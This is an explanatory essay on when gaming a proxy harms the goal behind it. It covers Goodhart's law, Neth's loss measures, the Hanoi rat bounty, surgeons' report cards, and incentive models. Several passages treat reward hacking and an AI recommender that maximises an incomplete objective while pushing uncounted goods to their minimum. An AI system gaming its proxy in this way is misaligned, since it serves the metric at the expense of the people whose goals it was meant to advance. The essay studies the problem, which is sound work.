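# When gaming a proxy does the most harm to the goal behind it

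## Proxies, gaming, and what counts as harm

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures and optimises in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Governments track gross domestic product because they cannot measure welfare, people who want to be healthy count their steps, and universities that want good research count citations. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal as its owner intended. Economists mostly call this problem Goodhart's law, and machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking. Proxies are useful because people have to make decisions even when their real values are too complicated to measure. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, therefore leaves open whether proxies are bad all things considered, and asks when maximising one leads to a bad outcome.

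Suppose a ministry of education wants children to be well educated but has no affordable way to observe whether they are. Every year it tests pupils in reading and mathematics, publishes each school's average and ties part of the school's budget to the result. The ministry is the principal, the body whose goal the arrangement should serve. The school is the agent, the party that earns the reward. In other cases the agent is a person, a firm or an AI system. The goal is a good education, and the proxy, or metric, is the average score. Optimisation pressure is how hard the arrangement pushes on the proxy. A threat to close the lowest-scoring schools exerts far more pressure than a league table that nobody reads. Pressure can also rise while the stakes stay the same, for instance when the ministry picks the best of ten thousand schools instead of the best of ten.

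A school under this pressure can teach reading and mathematics better. It can also spend the spring on practice papers, drop music to make room for more reading, or let a teacher change pupils' wrong answers after the test. All of these raise the average score, and a ministry that sees only the average cannot tell which the school did.

### What Goodhart and Strathern claimed

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England. He tells its history in an encyclopaedia entry, which a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the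 other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures that central banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, and says that it rested on "just some limited empirical observation".

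The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) about the auditing of British universities. Hoskin (1996) had already written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

The two formulations make different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and income, that held until a central bank tried to use one to control the other. Strathern's is about information, and she gave the example of the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between graduates the more everyone expects one.

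Neither claim implies that the goal gets worse. Test scores could stop distinguishing good schools from bad ones even if every school had improved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses ways AI could cause a catastrophe, argues that a correlation between proxy and target in past data does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It states explicitly that this does not mean every proxy turns harmful, or that more optimisation always makes the target worse.

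### Three outcomes and two baselines

Suppose that the ministry raises the stakes and average scores climb. Education may improve as well, though by less than it would have if the ministry could have rewarded education itself. Or it may stop improving: the schools have made the easy changes to their teaching, further points come from practice papers, and the extra effort is wasted. Or it may end up below where it started, because the schools have given up things that mattered more than what they gained. A single school system can pass through all of these as the pressure grows. (Some authors mark the worse end of this range with a name of its own. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) speaks of a strong Goodhart's law when proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the proxy's top values.)

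Neth defines two quantities that distinguish these outcomes. Ideal loss is the best achievable value of the goal minus its value when the proxy is maximised. Status-quo loss, which Neth calls actual proxy loss, is the goal's value before any optimisation minus its value when the proxy is maximised. If status-quo loss is positive, the principal would have done better not to optimise the proxy.

Neth's toy example gives them numbers. A principal cares equally about two things, say happiness and beauty, has limited resources to spend on them, and can measure only happiness. The goal is the sum of the two. Spending evenly would bring it to about 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leaves no beauty at all and brings it to about 4.25. If the principal began with 2 units of each, the goal stood at 4, and the losses are:

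ideal loss = 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39

status-quo loss = 4 − 4.25 = −0.25

The principal has missed most of the possible gain but is still slightly better off than before. If the principal instead starts with 3 units of each, the goal starts at 6. Ideal loss is still 2.39, but status-quo loss is now 1.75. The proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, but optimisation helped slightly in the first and did serious harm in the second, only because the second started from a better position. A metric that did some good in a neglected school system could therefore do harm in a well-run one, even if both systems ended up in the same condition.

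Ideal loss can never be smaller than status-quo loss, because staying put was one of the options. It will be above zero for nearly any proxy that leaves out something of value, so a positive ideal loss is weak evidence of anything having gone wrong. It does have a practical use. If finding out and maximising the real goal would cost some amount, Neth points out, paying that cost is worthwhile only when it is no larger than the ideal loss. Status-quo loss bears on the earlier decision, whether to introduce the metric at all. (Neth also gives conditions, which turn on how balanced the best state or the starting state is, under which each loss must be positive.)

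The starting point can also be the wrong baseline. If schools were already improving when the ministry introduced its test, the fair comparison is with where they would have been without it. A before-and-after comparison would miss the harm done by a metric that halted the improvement. In other cases, the goal rises to a peak and then falls, but stays above its starting value. Status-quo loss is then negative, even though optimising past the peak only did damage and the principal would have kept more of the gain by stopping there.

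Both losses also measure only damage to the principal's goal, but gaming can harm other people too. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who publishes a formula for scoring people, knowing that they will pay to alter their recorded data. In the simplest version, the statistician works out how much everyone will inflate their score and subtracts that amount, so the predictions are as accurate as they would have been with honest data. People still pay for the manipulation, though nobody gains from it, because anyone who stopped would score below their true level.

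### Causal diagrams

Whether a rise in the proxy helps or hurts the goal depends on what produced the rise, which a causal diagram can show with variables and arrows. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as a school's average score or its weekly hours of music. An arrow from sleep to score means that how well pupils sleep directly affects how they score, which makes sleep a parent of the score and the score a child of sleep. Two variables that share a parent are siblings. The arrows never form a loop. Mateusz writes in *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that the value of each variable is a function of its parents and its own random component.

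The diagrams let us distinguish between observing a variable and setting it. We observe a variable when we learn its value without changing anything, and we set it when we fix its value ourselves. Once a variable is set, its parents no longer affect it, but its children respond to the new value as they would to any other. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) uses the example of wedding rings. The number of rings that people buy in April predicts the number of weddings in June and, more loosely, the number of births a year or so later. A government that wants to slow population growth notices this and restricts the sale of rings. Couples then marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and ring sales no longer predict weddings or births.

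In a simplified causal diagram of the case, couples' plans to start a family affect both ring sales and births, but ring sales don't affect births. Someone who observes a drop in ring sales should expect fewer births, because the drop is evidence that fewer couples plan to start a family. If a government sets ring sales low, it breaks the link between plans and ring sales but leaves the plans and births unchanged. The correlation between ring sales and births was real, as Steele stresses, but it depended on how people behaved when the data were collected.

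A high average test score is decent evidence of good teaching when no rewards or penalties depend on it. A ministry that pays schools for high averages does not set the scores directly, but it gives every school a reason to act on whichever causes of the score are easiest to change.

### Wanted, neutral and unwanted parents

The ministry wants schools to raise test scores through some of their direct causes and not others. Knowledge of reading and mathematics is a wanted cause because it raises the score and the ministry would want more of it even if there were no test.

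Familiarity with the test format is a neutral parent of the score. Pupils who know how to fill in the answer sheet, how long to spend on a question and when to guess will score higher, but the ministry does not mind whether they have these skills. A little familiarity may make the test more accurate, because a child who knows the mathematics but misreads the answer sheet gets a score that is too low.

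An unwanted parent is a cause of the metric that the principal wants less of, such as time taken from history, music or other subjects outside the test. Moving an hour from music to reading practice adds to the score, but children get less of the music the ministry wanted them to have. Hood, writing for the New Zealand organisation The Education Hub, reports that a number of educators saw increasing pressure under the country's National Standards to concentrate on mathematics and literacy at the expense of a more rounded curriculum. This is evidence that teachers were worried, but it doesn't establish how many hours moved or what pupils lost.

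Whether moving school hours from music to reading counts as harm depends on the principal's preferences, not on the variables themselves. A ministry that thought its schools had neglected reading would welcome some of the shift. Even a ministry that values music gains something, because the extra practice also teaches children to read. Education as a whole gets worse only when the lost music was worth more than the added reading. It may well improve as the first few hours are moved and get worse as more follow.

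Neutral parents need a similar qualification. They can do harm, but only by displacing something else. Practice papers are harmless in themselves, but they take time, and if the school takes that time from music or proper teaching, it has reduced something the ministry wanted.

### Where the proxy stands relative to the goal

Mateusz's essay extends a scheme by Justin Shovelain and Jeremy Gillen, who sort proxies by their position in the diagram. They distinguish four positions.

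| Position of the proxy | Arrows | Example | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | proxy → goal | money, for happiness | more money stops adding to happiness, and earning it takes time from friends |
| Child | goal → proxy | a test for a few common contaminants, for water quality | the water contains something outside the test |
| Sibling | shared cause → proxy, shared cause → goal | an entrance test, for doing a job well, with skill as the shared cause | candidates learn the questions beforehand |
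| Disconnected | no causal link | the number of pirates, for the world's temperature | changing the number of pirates leaves the temperature alone |

A proxy's position depends on what the principal's goal is. If the ministry wanted only knowledge of reading and mathematics, the test score would be a child of the goal. But the ministry wants a broad education, and that knowledge is only one of its several causes, so the score is a sibling of the goal. A school can then raise scores honestly, by improving students' knowledge of the tested subjects, while their education as a whole gets worse because they learn less of everything else.

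To predict whether gaming a proxy will harm the goal, we need to know whether the action that moves the proxy also affects the goal, directly or indirectly, and whether that effect is negative. The proxy's causal position alone is not enough to tell us. Pushing on a proxy that is causally disconnected from the goal mostly wastes effort, while people can make themselves less happy by pursuing money even though money is a cause of happiness.

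### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant proposed the most widely used classification, which sorts cases by mechanism, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed it more formally. In regressional failure, the highest scorers tend to be worse than their scores suggest, because selecting for high scores also selects for luck. In extremal failure, strong pressure on the metric pushes the system into a range where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. In causal failure, the principal's own intervention breaks that relationship. In adversarial failure, an agent with different aims breaks it.

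One case can involve several mechanisms. Some of the breakdown that Goodhart noticed in 1975 may have been regressional, since each central bank had chosen the measure of money with the best record, and the best record is usually partly due to luck. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no imperfect metric can avoid regressional failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) still suggests that it is the easiest of the four mechanisms to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount for the noise.

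The classification describes how a proxy fails, but each mechanism can do very different amounts of damage. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest regressional model, with normally distributed noise, options that score above a high cut-off are still better on average than the rest, so the principal gains from choosing them, though less than expected from the scores. In one of their causal examples, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking generally. This weakens the relationship between scores on two different tests, but they note that the overall outcome is not necessarily worse than with no training. They also class the same act differently depending on who commits it. Changing pupils' grades is a causal failure if the teacher is the principal and an adversarial failure if the teacher is an agent working to someone else's target, but the pupils have learned the same amount in both cases.

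## Rat bounties and surgeons' report cards: paying for a number that harmful acts also raise

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi offered residents money for rat tails because it feared that rats would bring bubonic plague into the city. Some residents bred rats so they could deliver more tails. The episode, like a similar story about cobras in Delhi, has become a stock example of a reward that makes a problem worse. It is unusually easy to analyse because residents could get a tail by killing a rat, by cutting off its tail and letting it go, or by breeding another rat.

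### What happened in Hanoi

Most of this account comes from what Michael Vann, a historian at Sacramento State University, told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The French built modern sewers in Hanoi in the 1890s. Brown rats arrived on ships and trains from China and settled in the sewers, and there were reports of rats climbing out of toilets in French homes. Plague was then spreading from southern China, and French researchers had recently worked out that rat fleas carried it. The city wanted its Vietnamese sewer workers to hunt the rats, but the workers refused and went on strike. The city then offered the public a few cents for each rat tail.

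Officials asked for tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, as Vann explained in Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), so people could get paid without killing a rat. About three months in, the authorities found live rats without tails outside the city. Some people were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed. The authorities also found rat farms in villages on the edge of Hanoi, and a black market that brought in rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

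Vann found a file of daily kill counts in the French colonial archives. The counts start at a few hundred rats a day in the spring of 1902, pass 20,000 on one day in June and drop to zero in July. Vann told Franceschini that the authorities came to think it was more effective to impose quarantines, burn the belongings of the sick and seize corpses, although those measures angered residents.

### How good the evidence is

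Vann's file held about a hundred printed forms with no explanation. He pieced the rest together from memoirs, medical records and other archives in France and Vietnam, and Vann and Clarke reproduce some of the primary sources in their illustrated book. The tailless rats and the farms therefore seem reasonably well supported, but the details are less certain. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* describes the paper trail as disorganised and incomplete, and gives the peak as 20,112 rats on June 21. On the radio programme Freakonomics, Vann read out 20,114 for June 12. The programme also attributes the counts to exterminators the city hired before it offered the bounty, but in his conversation with Franceschini the large numbers come from the bounty.

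The forms record only dead rats, so they cannot show how many live ones Hanoi had before or after the bounty. The bounty plausibly increased the rat population, but these counts cannot establish that it did.

The cobra story is better known, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In the usual version, the British authorities in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people farmed cobras for the money, the authorities cancelled the bounty, and the farmers released their now worthless snakes. Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024) credits the German economist Horst Siebert with coining the term "cobra effect" in a 2001 book, and reports little evidence that the events took place. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) comes to the same view. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an investigation by the Indian group Friends of Snakes Society, rejects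 the story as a myth. The Bombay Natural History Society looked into the rumours in 1887 and judged it highly improbable that anyone was breeding cobras in confinement.

One official did foresee trouble with cobra rewards in Bangalore, according to correspondence from the early 1870s that O'Brien (2012) quotes in a piece for the British Library. He expected people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them "alive until required for the market". He thought the government would spend without limit and Bangalore would still have nearly as many cobras as ever, but he did not predict an increase.

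Unlike both of these cases, a pig bounty in Georgia came with an estimate of the living population. In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post, began paying hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig. Robert Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher at Auburn University, put the population at around 1,000 when the bounty began. A year and a half later hunters had reported more than 1,000 kills, but Holtfreter told Freakonomics that his tracking and trapping data showed the population was growing. Some tails probably came from farms or butchers, though almost nobody at the post thought such cheating was widespread. The post had also given hunters free bait, including leftovers from its cafeterias. Hunters might shoot three or four pigs at a feeding site while fifteen others ate well and went on to have more young. A drought was ending at the same time, which would also have helped the pigs, so the bounty's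 share of the increase is unclear. The case does suggest that people can raise a metric in harmful ways without fraud, since the bait that honest hunters put out helped them collect tails but also fed the pigs.

### Three ways to produce a tail

The city pays for rat tails because it wants people to kill rats. Catching a rat, cutting off its tail and releasing it is roughly neutral, since the city pays but the number of rats stays the same. Breeding rats for their tails works against the city's goal if the extra animals end up alive in the city.

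Von Gaudecker and Stenhammar's lecture slides, *Proxy failure*, show the first part of this in a diagram. Killing rats leads to both fewer rats and more tails, while cutting off tails leads only to more tails. In this diagram, the bounty can waste money but can't add rats. To include breeding, the diagram would need another node with one arrow to tails and one to the rat population. The second arrow is how the bounty could increase the number of rats.

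A farmed rat adds to the city's rat population if the farmer cuts off its tail and releases it, but not if he kills it, though the city pays for the tail either way. If officials had paid only for whole carcasses, people would have had to kill every rat, farmed or wild, to collect the bounty. Farming would then have had little effect on the number of rats in the city until officials cancelled the bounty and farmers had live rats to get rid of, which is how the cobra story ends.

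Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends "pre-gaming" a metric, which means working through the ways people could game it before adopting it. Officials in Hanoi might have realized through this exercise that a tail, unlike a carcass, doesn't prove a rat is dead. They would not have learned how many people would farm rats and how many would hunt them, because that depends on what each activity costs and what the city pays.

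### What happens as the reward rises

Economists study this with the multitask model from Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), in which an agent divides effort among several activities and the principal can reward only what it measures. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes the mismatch between metric and goal as an angle. A simple version of the model, without risk, is enough here.

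The agent earns p for each unit of the metric and chooses an effort eᵢ for each activity i. A unit of that effort adds mᵢ to the metric and gᵢ to the goal. The effort costs the agent ½kᵢeᵢ², so each further unit costs more than the last, and a high kᵢ means that the activity quickly becomes expensive. The agent's gain from activity i is

p mᵢ eᵢ − ½ kᵢ eᵢ²

One more unit of effort brings in p mᵢ and costs kᵢ eᵢ. The agent stops where the two are equal:

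eᵢ = p mᵢ / kᵢ

The goal changes by gᵢ for each unit of effort. Adding up over all the activities gives

change in goal = p × Σ gᵢ mᵢ / kᵢ

The sum is the rate at which the goal changes as the reward rises. If it is negative, every increase in the reward does harm.

Take killing and breeding. Each produces one tail per unit of effort, so m = 1 for both. Killing removes a rat (g = 1). Breeding here means raising a rat, taking its tail and releasing it, which adds a rat (g = −1). Suppose that killing is the more expensive activity, with k = 2 against k = 1 for breeding. The rate is then

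(1 × 1)/2 + (−1 × 1)/1 = −0.5

| Bounty per tail | Rats killed | Rats bred and released | Tails delivered | Change in live rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | +4 |

An official who saw only the tails would conclude that the programme was working and might well raise the bounty. Each time the bounty rises, people do kill more rats, but they breed even more.

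If the costs were reversed, with killing at 1 and breeding at 2, the rate would be +0.5 and the same bounty would reduce the number of rats, even though the causal diagram would be the same. An unwanted parent makes harm possible, but the reward does net harm only if it leads people to do more harm through that parent than good through the others.

In this model the harm is proportional to the bounty, so a smaller bounty does less damage but never does any good. That changes if breeding has a start-up cost, such as 2 for cages. Breeding earns p²/2 before that cost, so it is profitable only when the bounty p exceeds 2. Just below that level, people kill about one rat and breed none. Just above it, they still kill about one but also breed and release two. The bounty therefore helps up to the threshold and does net harm beyond it. Manheim's advice to limit the strength of an incentive makes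 most sense in cases like this, though a principal would need to know roughly where the threshold is.

### The angle between the metric and the goal

When all activities have the same cost k, the sign condition has a simple geometric form. Draw a graph with one axis for each activity. The values of mᵢ form an arrow that points in the direction in which effort raises the metric fastest, and the values of gᵢ form another arrow for the goal. If θ is the angle between them, and |m| and |g| are their lengths, then

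Σ gᵢ mᵢ / k = |m| |g| cos θ / k

Lengths and costs are positive, so the sign depends only on cos θ, which is negative when the angle is more than 90 degrees. This is because, with equal costs, a higher reward makes the agent expand every activity in proportion to its effect on the metric, which moves the agent along the metric's arrow. That movement makes some progress towards the goal when the angle is below 90 degrees, but leads away from the goal when the angle is above 90 degrees.

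With killing as the first coordinate and breeding as the second, the proxy's arrow is (1, 1) and the goal's is (1, −1), so they are at right angles. If killing and breeding cost the same, the bounty would lead to as many new rats as dead ones. If each released rat led to two extra rats instead of one, the goal's arrow would be (1, −2) and the angle about 108 degrees, so the bounty would do harm.

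When activities have different costs, we divide each mᵢ and gᵢ by the square root of kᵢ before drawing the arrows. This gives lower-cost activities more weight because people do more of them. In the original example, where killing costs twice as much as breeding, the angle widens from 90 to about 109 degrees.

### When useless effort does harm

Cutting and releasing has g = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum, however many tails it produces. It can still make the bounty a bad bargain. Suppose that a dead rat is worth 1 to the city, and that the city must in the end cover the cost of residents' effort. The best reward is then

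p = (Σ gᵢ mᵢ / kᵢ) / (Σ mᵢ² / kᵢ)

If people can only kill rats, at k = 2, the best bounty is 1. If they can also cut off tails and release the rats, at k = 1, the best bounty falls to a third. This useless activity makes a high bounty wasteful, though it doesn't make the bounty harmful to the goal. When k is the same for every activity, the formula for the best reward becomes |g| cos θ / |m|, so the best reward shrinks as the angle θ widens and reaches zero at 90 degrees.

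So far each activity's cost has been independent of the others. In practice people have a limited number of hours, and Holmström and Milgrom were particularly interested in rewards for one task that draw effort away from another. Suppose that residents already kill some rats because they do not want them in the house, as if they earned a private reward of 2 per kill. Suppose too that time spent cutting tails makes killing more costly, and the reverse, which adds 1.2 × killing × cutting to the total cost. With the same k values as before, the residents choose

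killing = (2 + p − 1.2 × cutting) / 2

The bounty directly encourages residents to kill rats, but it also encourages them to cut tails off live ones, which reduces killing. Without a bounty, residents kill 1 rat. At a bounty of 3, they kill 2.5 and have not yet started cutting. As the bounty rises further, cutting replaces killing. At 7.2 they kill only 1 rat, and at 10 they kill none and deliver ten tails from live rats. Above 7.2, the city is worse off than it was without the bounty, only because residents kill fewer rats, since nobody has bred any.

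Hanoi may have had another kind of displacement. A rat without a tail earned no bounty, so once somebody had cut off a rat's tail and released it, nobody else had a financial reason to kill it.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Health economists have used far better data to measure the effects of a similar conflict. Coronary bypass surgery gives blood a new route around a blocked artery in the heart. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate among bypass patients, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These publications, which became known as report cards, put pressure on hospitals and surgeons through reputation and referrals, not through a payment per survivor.

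A surgeon can lower the published death rate by operating better, which is what patients want, or by turning away people who are likely to die, which hurts those the operation would have helped. The states tried to remove the reward for turning patients away by adjusting the figures for how ill each patient was.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, explain why the adjustment may fail. Surgeons can see signs of risk that the state's database does not contain. Weak surgeons do almost as well as strong ones on healthy patients, so they can hide the difference by choosing healthy patients. And even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals help it much less. In one survey they cite, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates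 for bypass surgery.

Dranove and colleagues used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in all other states over the same years. Surgeons choose their bypass patients, so better results among those patients could come from better surgery or from easier cases. The study therefore followed about 1.77 million elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had an operation, because hospitals have little chance to select who arrives with such an emergency.

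Bypass patients in the two states became healthier as a group compared with those elsewhere. The study measured prior illness by hospital spending and days in hospital during the year before admission, and both fell by roughly 4 to 5 percent. Heart-attack patients showed no such fall. The table gives the estimated effects of the report cards on heart-attack patients, in percentage points. "Sicker" patients are the 29 percent who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack.

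| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| Angioplasty (widening the artery with a balloon) | −1.73 | −1.50 |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.20 | +2.07 |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | −0.15 | +0.40 |
| Death | +0.37 | +0.35 |

The extra operations went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients received no more bypasses and fewer angioplasties, and their rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by two percentage points. That is a large increase, since the rate across all heart-attack patients in 1994 was 9.4 percent. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The estimates in the table are not statistically distinguishable from zero, though sicker patients' mortality rose by a statistically significant 0.82 points under the assumption that New York's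 report cards took effect in 1993 instead of 1991.

Meanwhile the metric improved. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had done, they found that mortality within a year fell by about one percentage point. The earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care, but Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to healthier patients having the surgery.

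Report cards also seem to have improved the matching of patients to hospitals, with teaching hospitals treating more of the severely ill. The study still concluded that report cards reduced welfare in the short run, because hospital spending on heart-attack patients rose by about 4 percent while their health outcomes got worse.

### How far the finding holds

Only two states had these report cards, so anything else that changed there in the early 1990s could distort the result. The authors repeated the analysis, comparing those two states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. The rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained large.

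Another of their checks, which matters more for the overall verdict, allows for New York and Pennsylvania having been on a separate trend before the report cards. The effect on heart failure for the average patient then almost disappears, at 0.01 points. Sicker patients still do worse, by about 1.6 points, but healthier patients do better by about 0.6, and there are more than twice as many of them. The evidence of harm to sicker patients is therefore stronger than the evidence of harm to patients as a whole. Whether the report cards set back the state's goal depends partly on how the state weighs sicker patients' losses against healthier patients' gains.

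The study also covers at most the first four years. Turning a patient away is very easy for a surgeon, while improving a surgical team takes time and money. In the multitask model, k is low for selection from the start, but for better surgery it starts high and may fall over the years. Dranove and colleagues say that long-run gains in quality could outweigh the early damage, as weak surgeons leave and others invest in their skills.

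Later work gives some support to this more hopeful view. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a post on the blog Healthcare Economist, cites studies by Chen and Meinecke and by Dranove and colleagues. According to the post, both found that publishing report cards led to selection and to better quality. The post adds that selection by surgeons is hard to isolate because patients are choosing surgeons at the same time. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013), Kolstad found that Pennsylvania's surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as to the profit at stake. Joynt and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2012) found that heart-attack patients were less likely to receive angioplasty in states that publicly reported its results, but that overall mortality was no different. Avoidance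 of risky patients thus seems to recur, but its net effect on patients varies or is too small to detect in deaths.

Dranove and colleagues suggest changing whom the report card counts. New York and Pennsylvania reported on everyone who had an operation, which let surgeons influence the figure by deciding whom to operate on. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness, and the researchers found no robust sign of selection there. Heart-failure rates among heart-attack patients in those two states fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. But the researchers doubt that these cruder report cards had much influence during the period, so this is weak evidence that the design works. The reasoning behind the design is stronger. A hospital can refuse to operate on a heart-attack patient, but that patient still counts in the figures if the report card covers everyone admitted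 with a heart attack.

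## Two goods and one budget: what happens to the good that is not counted

A surgical report card can count every heart-attack patient, but most people who set targets cannot measure everything they value. A ministry of education could add music and history to its tests and still not measure curiosity or kindness. Leaving these out can do harm even if schools do only honest work on what the ministry counts, because school hours are limited and every extra hour spent on a counted good must be taken from something else.

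### A model with a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They had in mind a designer who gives an AI system an incomplete objective, but the mathematics is not specific to AI, and Neth also applies it to test scores and publication counts.

The model describes the state of the world as a list of features, such as how much reading and how much music children learn. Each feature is a number that cannot fall below some minimum. Every state has a cost, which rises whenever any feature rises, and only states within a fixed budget are feasible. The goal depends on all the features and the proxy on only some of them, and each increases with every feature it depends on.

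The agent starts from the present state and moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as the budget allows. The model doesn't specify the agent's route, so the results hold for any agent that reaches this maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers' goal is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they reward those two. If no feature can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Maximising revenue and engagement brings each to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.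 When the system starts from a ranking that gives users plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting value, whichever two features the designers reward.

### Why the uncounted good falls to its minimum

The central result is that when a school's reading score is as high as it can go, the children learn no music, which the score does not count. Suppose they still learned some. The school could cut a little music without lowering the score, then spend the freed hours on reading and raise it. The score would therefore not have been at its highest.

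The same argument applies to every omitted feature, so if the agent settles on a final state, all of them must be at their lower bounds.

This proof does not use the goal, so the result is the same however much the principal cares about music, and however closely music and reading went together in the past. Neth points out that it even covers a proxy that shares no feature with the goal. If a principal cares only about x but rewards y because the two have been correlated, maximising y still drives x to its minimum. He suggests this as one reason correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

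The result does not yet show any harm. A principal may care so little about an omitted feature that gains elsewhere outweigh losing all of it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state may even be the best one.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y), which earlier served to illustrate ideal and status-quo loss, also shows how the damage builds up. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is

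2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of either feature uses twice as much of the budget as the unit before it. An even split of the budget maximizes the goal. 2ˣ and 2ʸ are then both 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and the goal is about 6.64.

Maximising x takes beauty to zero. Zero beauty still uses 2⁰ = 1 of the budget, which leaves 19 for happiness, so happiness reaches log₂ 19, or about 4.25.

Suppose that the agent starts with 3 units of each and spends any unused budget before it takes anything from beauty.

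| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Budget used | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Spare budget all spent | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty gone | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Two units gone | 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

Someone who watches only the proxy sees an improvement at every stage, but the goal improves only at first, while there is budget to spare. After that, each small gain in happiness reduces beauty by 2ˣ/2ʸ times as much. That ratio rises from 1.5 when the spare budget runs out to 4 when beauty is down to two units, and to 19 at the end. The last quarter of a unit of happiness lowers beauty by two units.

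If the agent starts with 2 units of each good, it has used only 8 of its budget of 20. It can double happiness to 4 before beauty loses anything, which raises the goal from 4 to 6. The goal then falls along the same path to 4.25. The principal ends up slightly better off than at the start, but loses most of the initial gain.

In this example, any starting point worth more than about 4.25 ends in a loss. A better starting point also tends to leave less spare budget, so the goal starts to fall sooner.

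### How large the loss can become

Beauty cannot fall below zero in the example, which limits the damage. Suppose it could fall to −10. When the agent maximises happiness, happiness then reaches 4.32 instead of 4.25, and the goal drops to about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness is still about 4.32, but the goal is about −95.7. Happiness can never exceed log₂ 20, but the agent will give up any amount of beauty for a slight gain in happiness.

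Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Their condition, which Neth calls Compactness, applies to the set of states that fit the budget and give the goal a value of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. For every u, this set must be compact, meaning that it includes its edge and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. So if we change the world far enough in any direction, we either exceed the budget or push the goal below u. The happiness example meets this condition because neither feature can exceed 4.32, so if their sum is at least u, neither can be lower than u − 4.32.

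Their theorem holds that Compactness is equivalent to a guarantee about every proxy that leaves something out. For any omitted feature and any value u, however bad, maximising the proxy will bring the goal down to u or below if that feature's lower bound is low enough.

Compactness gives this guarantee because it ensures that the proxy has a maximum among the feasible states in which the goal is at least u. From the state that reaches this maximum, the agent can raise the proxy further by reducing the omitted feature slightly to increase a counted one, provided that the lower bound permits it. An agent that keeps raising the proxy must eventually exceed that maximum, and from then on the goal is below u.

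Neth also gives an example that fails the condition. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The proxy leaves out x, which the principal values, but moving a unit of budget from x to y always adds one to the goal. Maximising the proxy therefore maximises the goal too, whatever the lower bounds are.

Diminishing returns usually prevent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the amount that a little more of it adds to the goal, divided by the amount it adds to the cost. Compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as there is more of it, along with two technical conditions. (Features must contribute separately to both the goal and the cost, and an extra unit of any feature must always cost at least some fixed amount.)

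### Neth's replacements for Compactness

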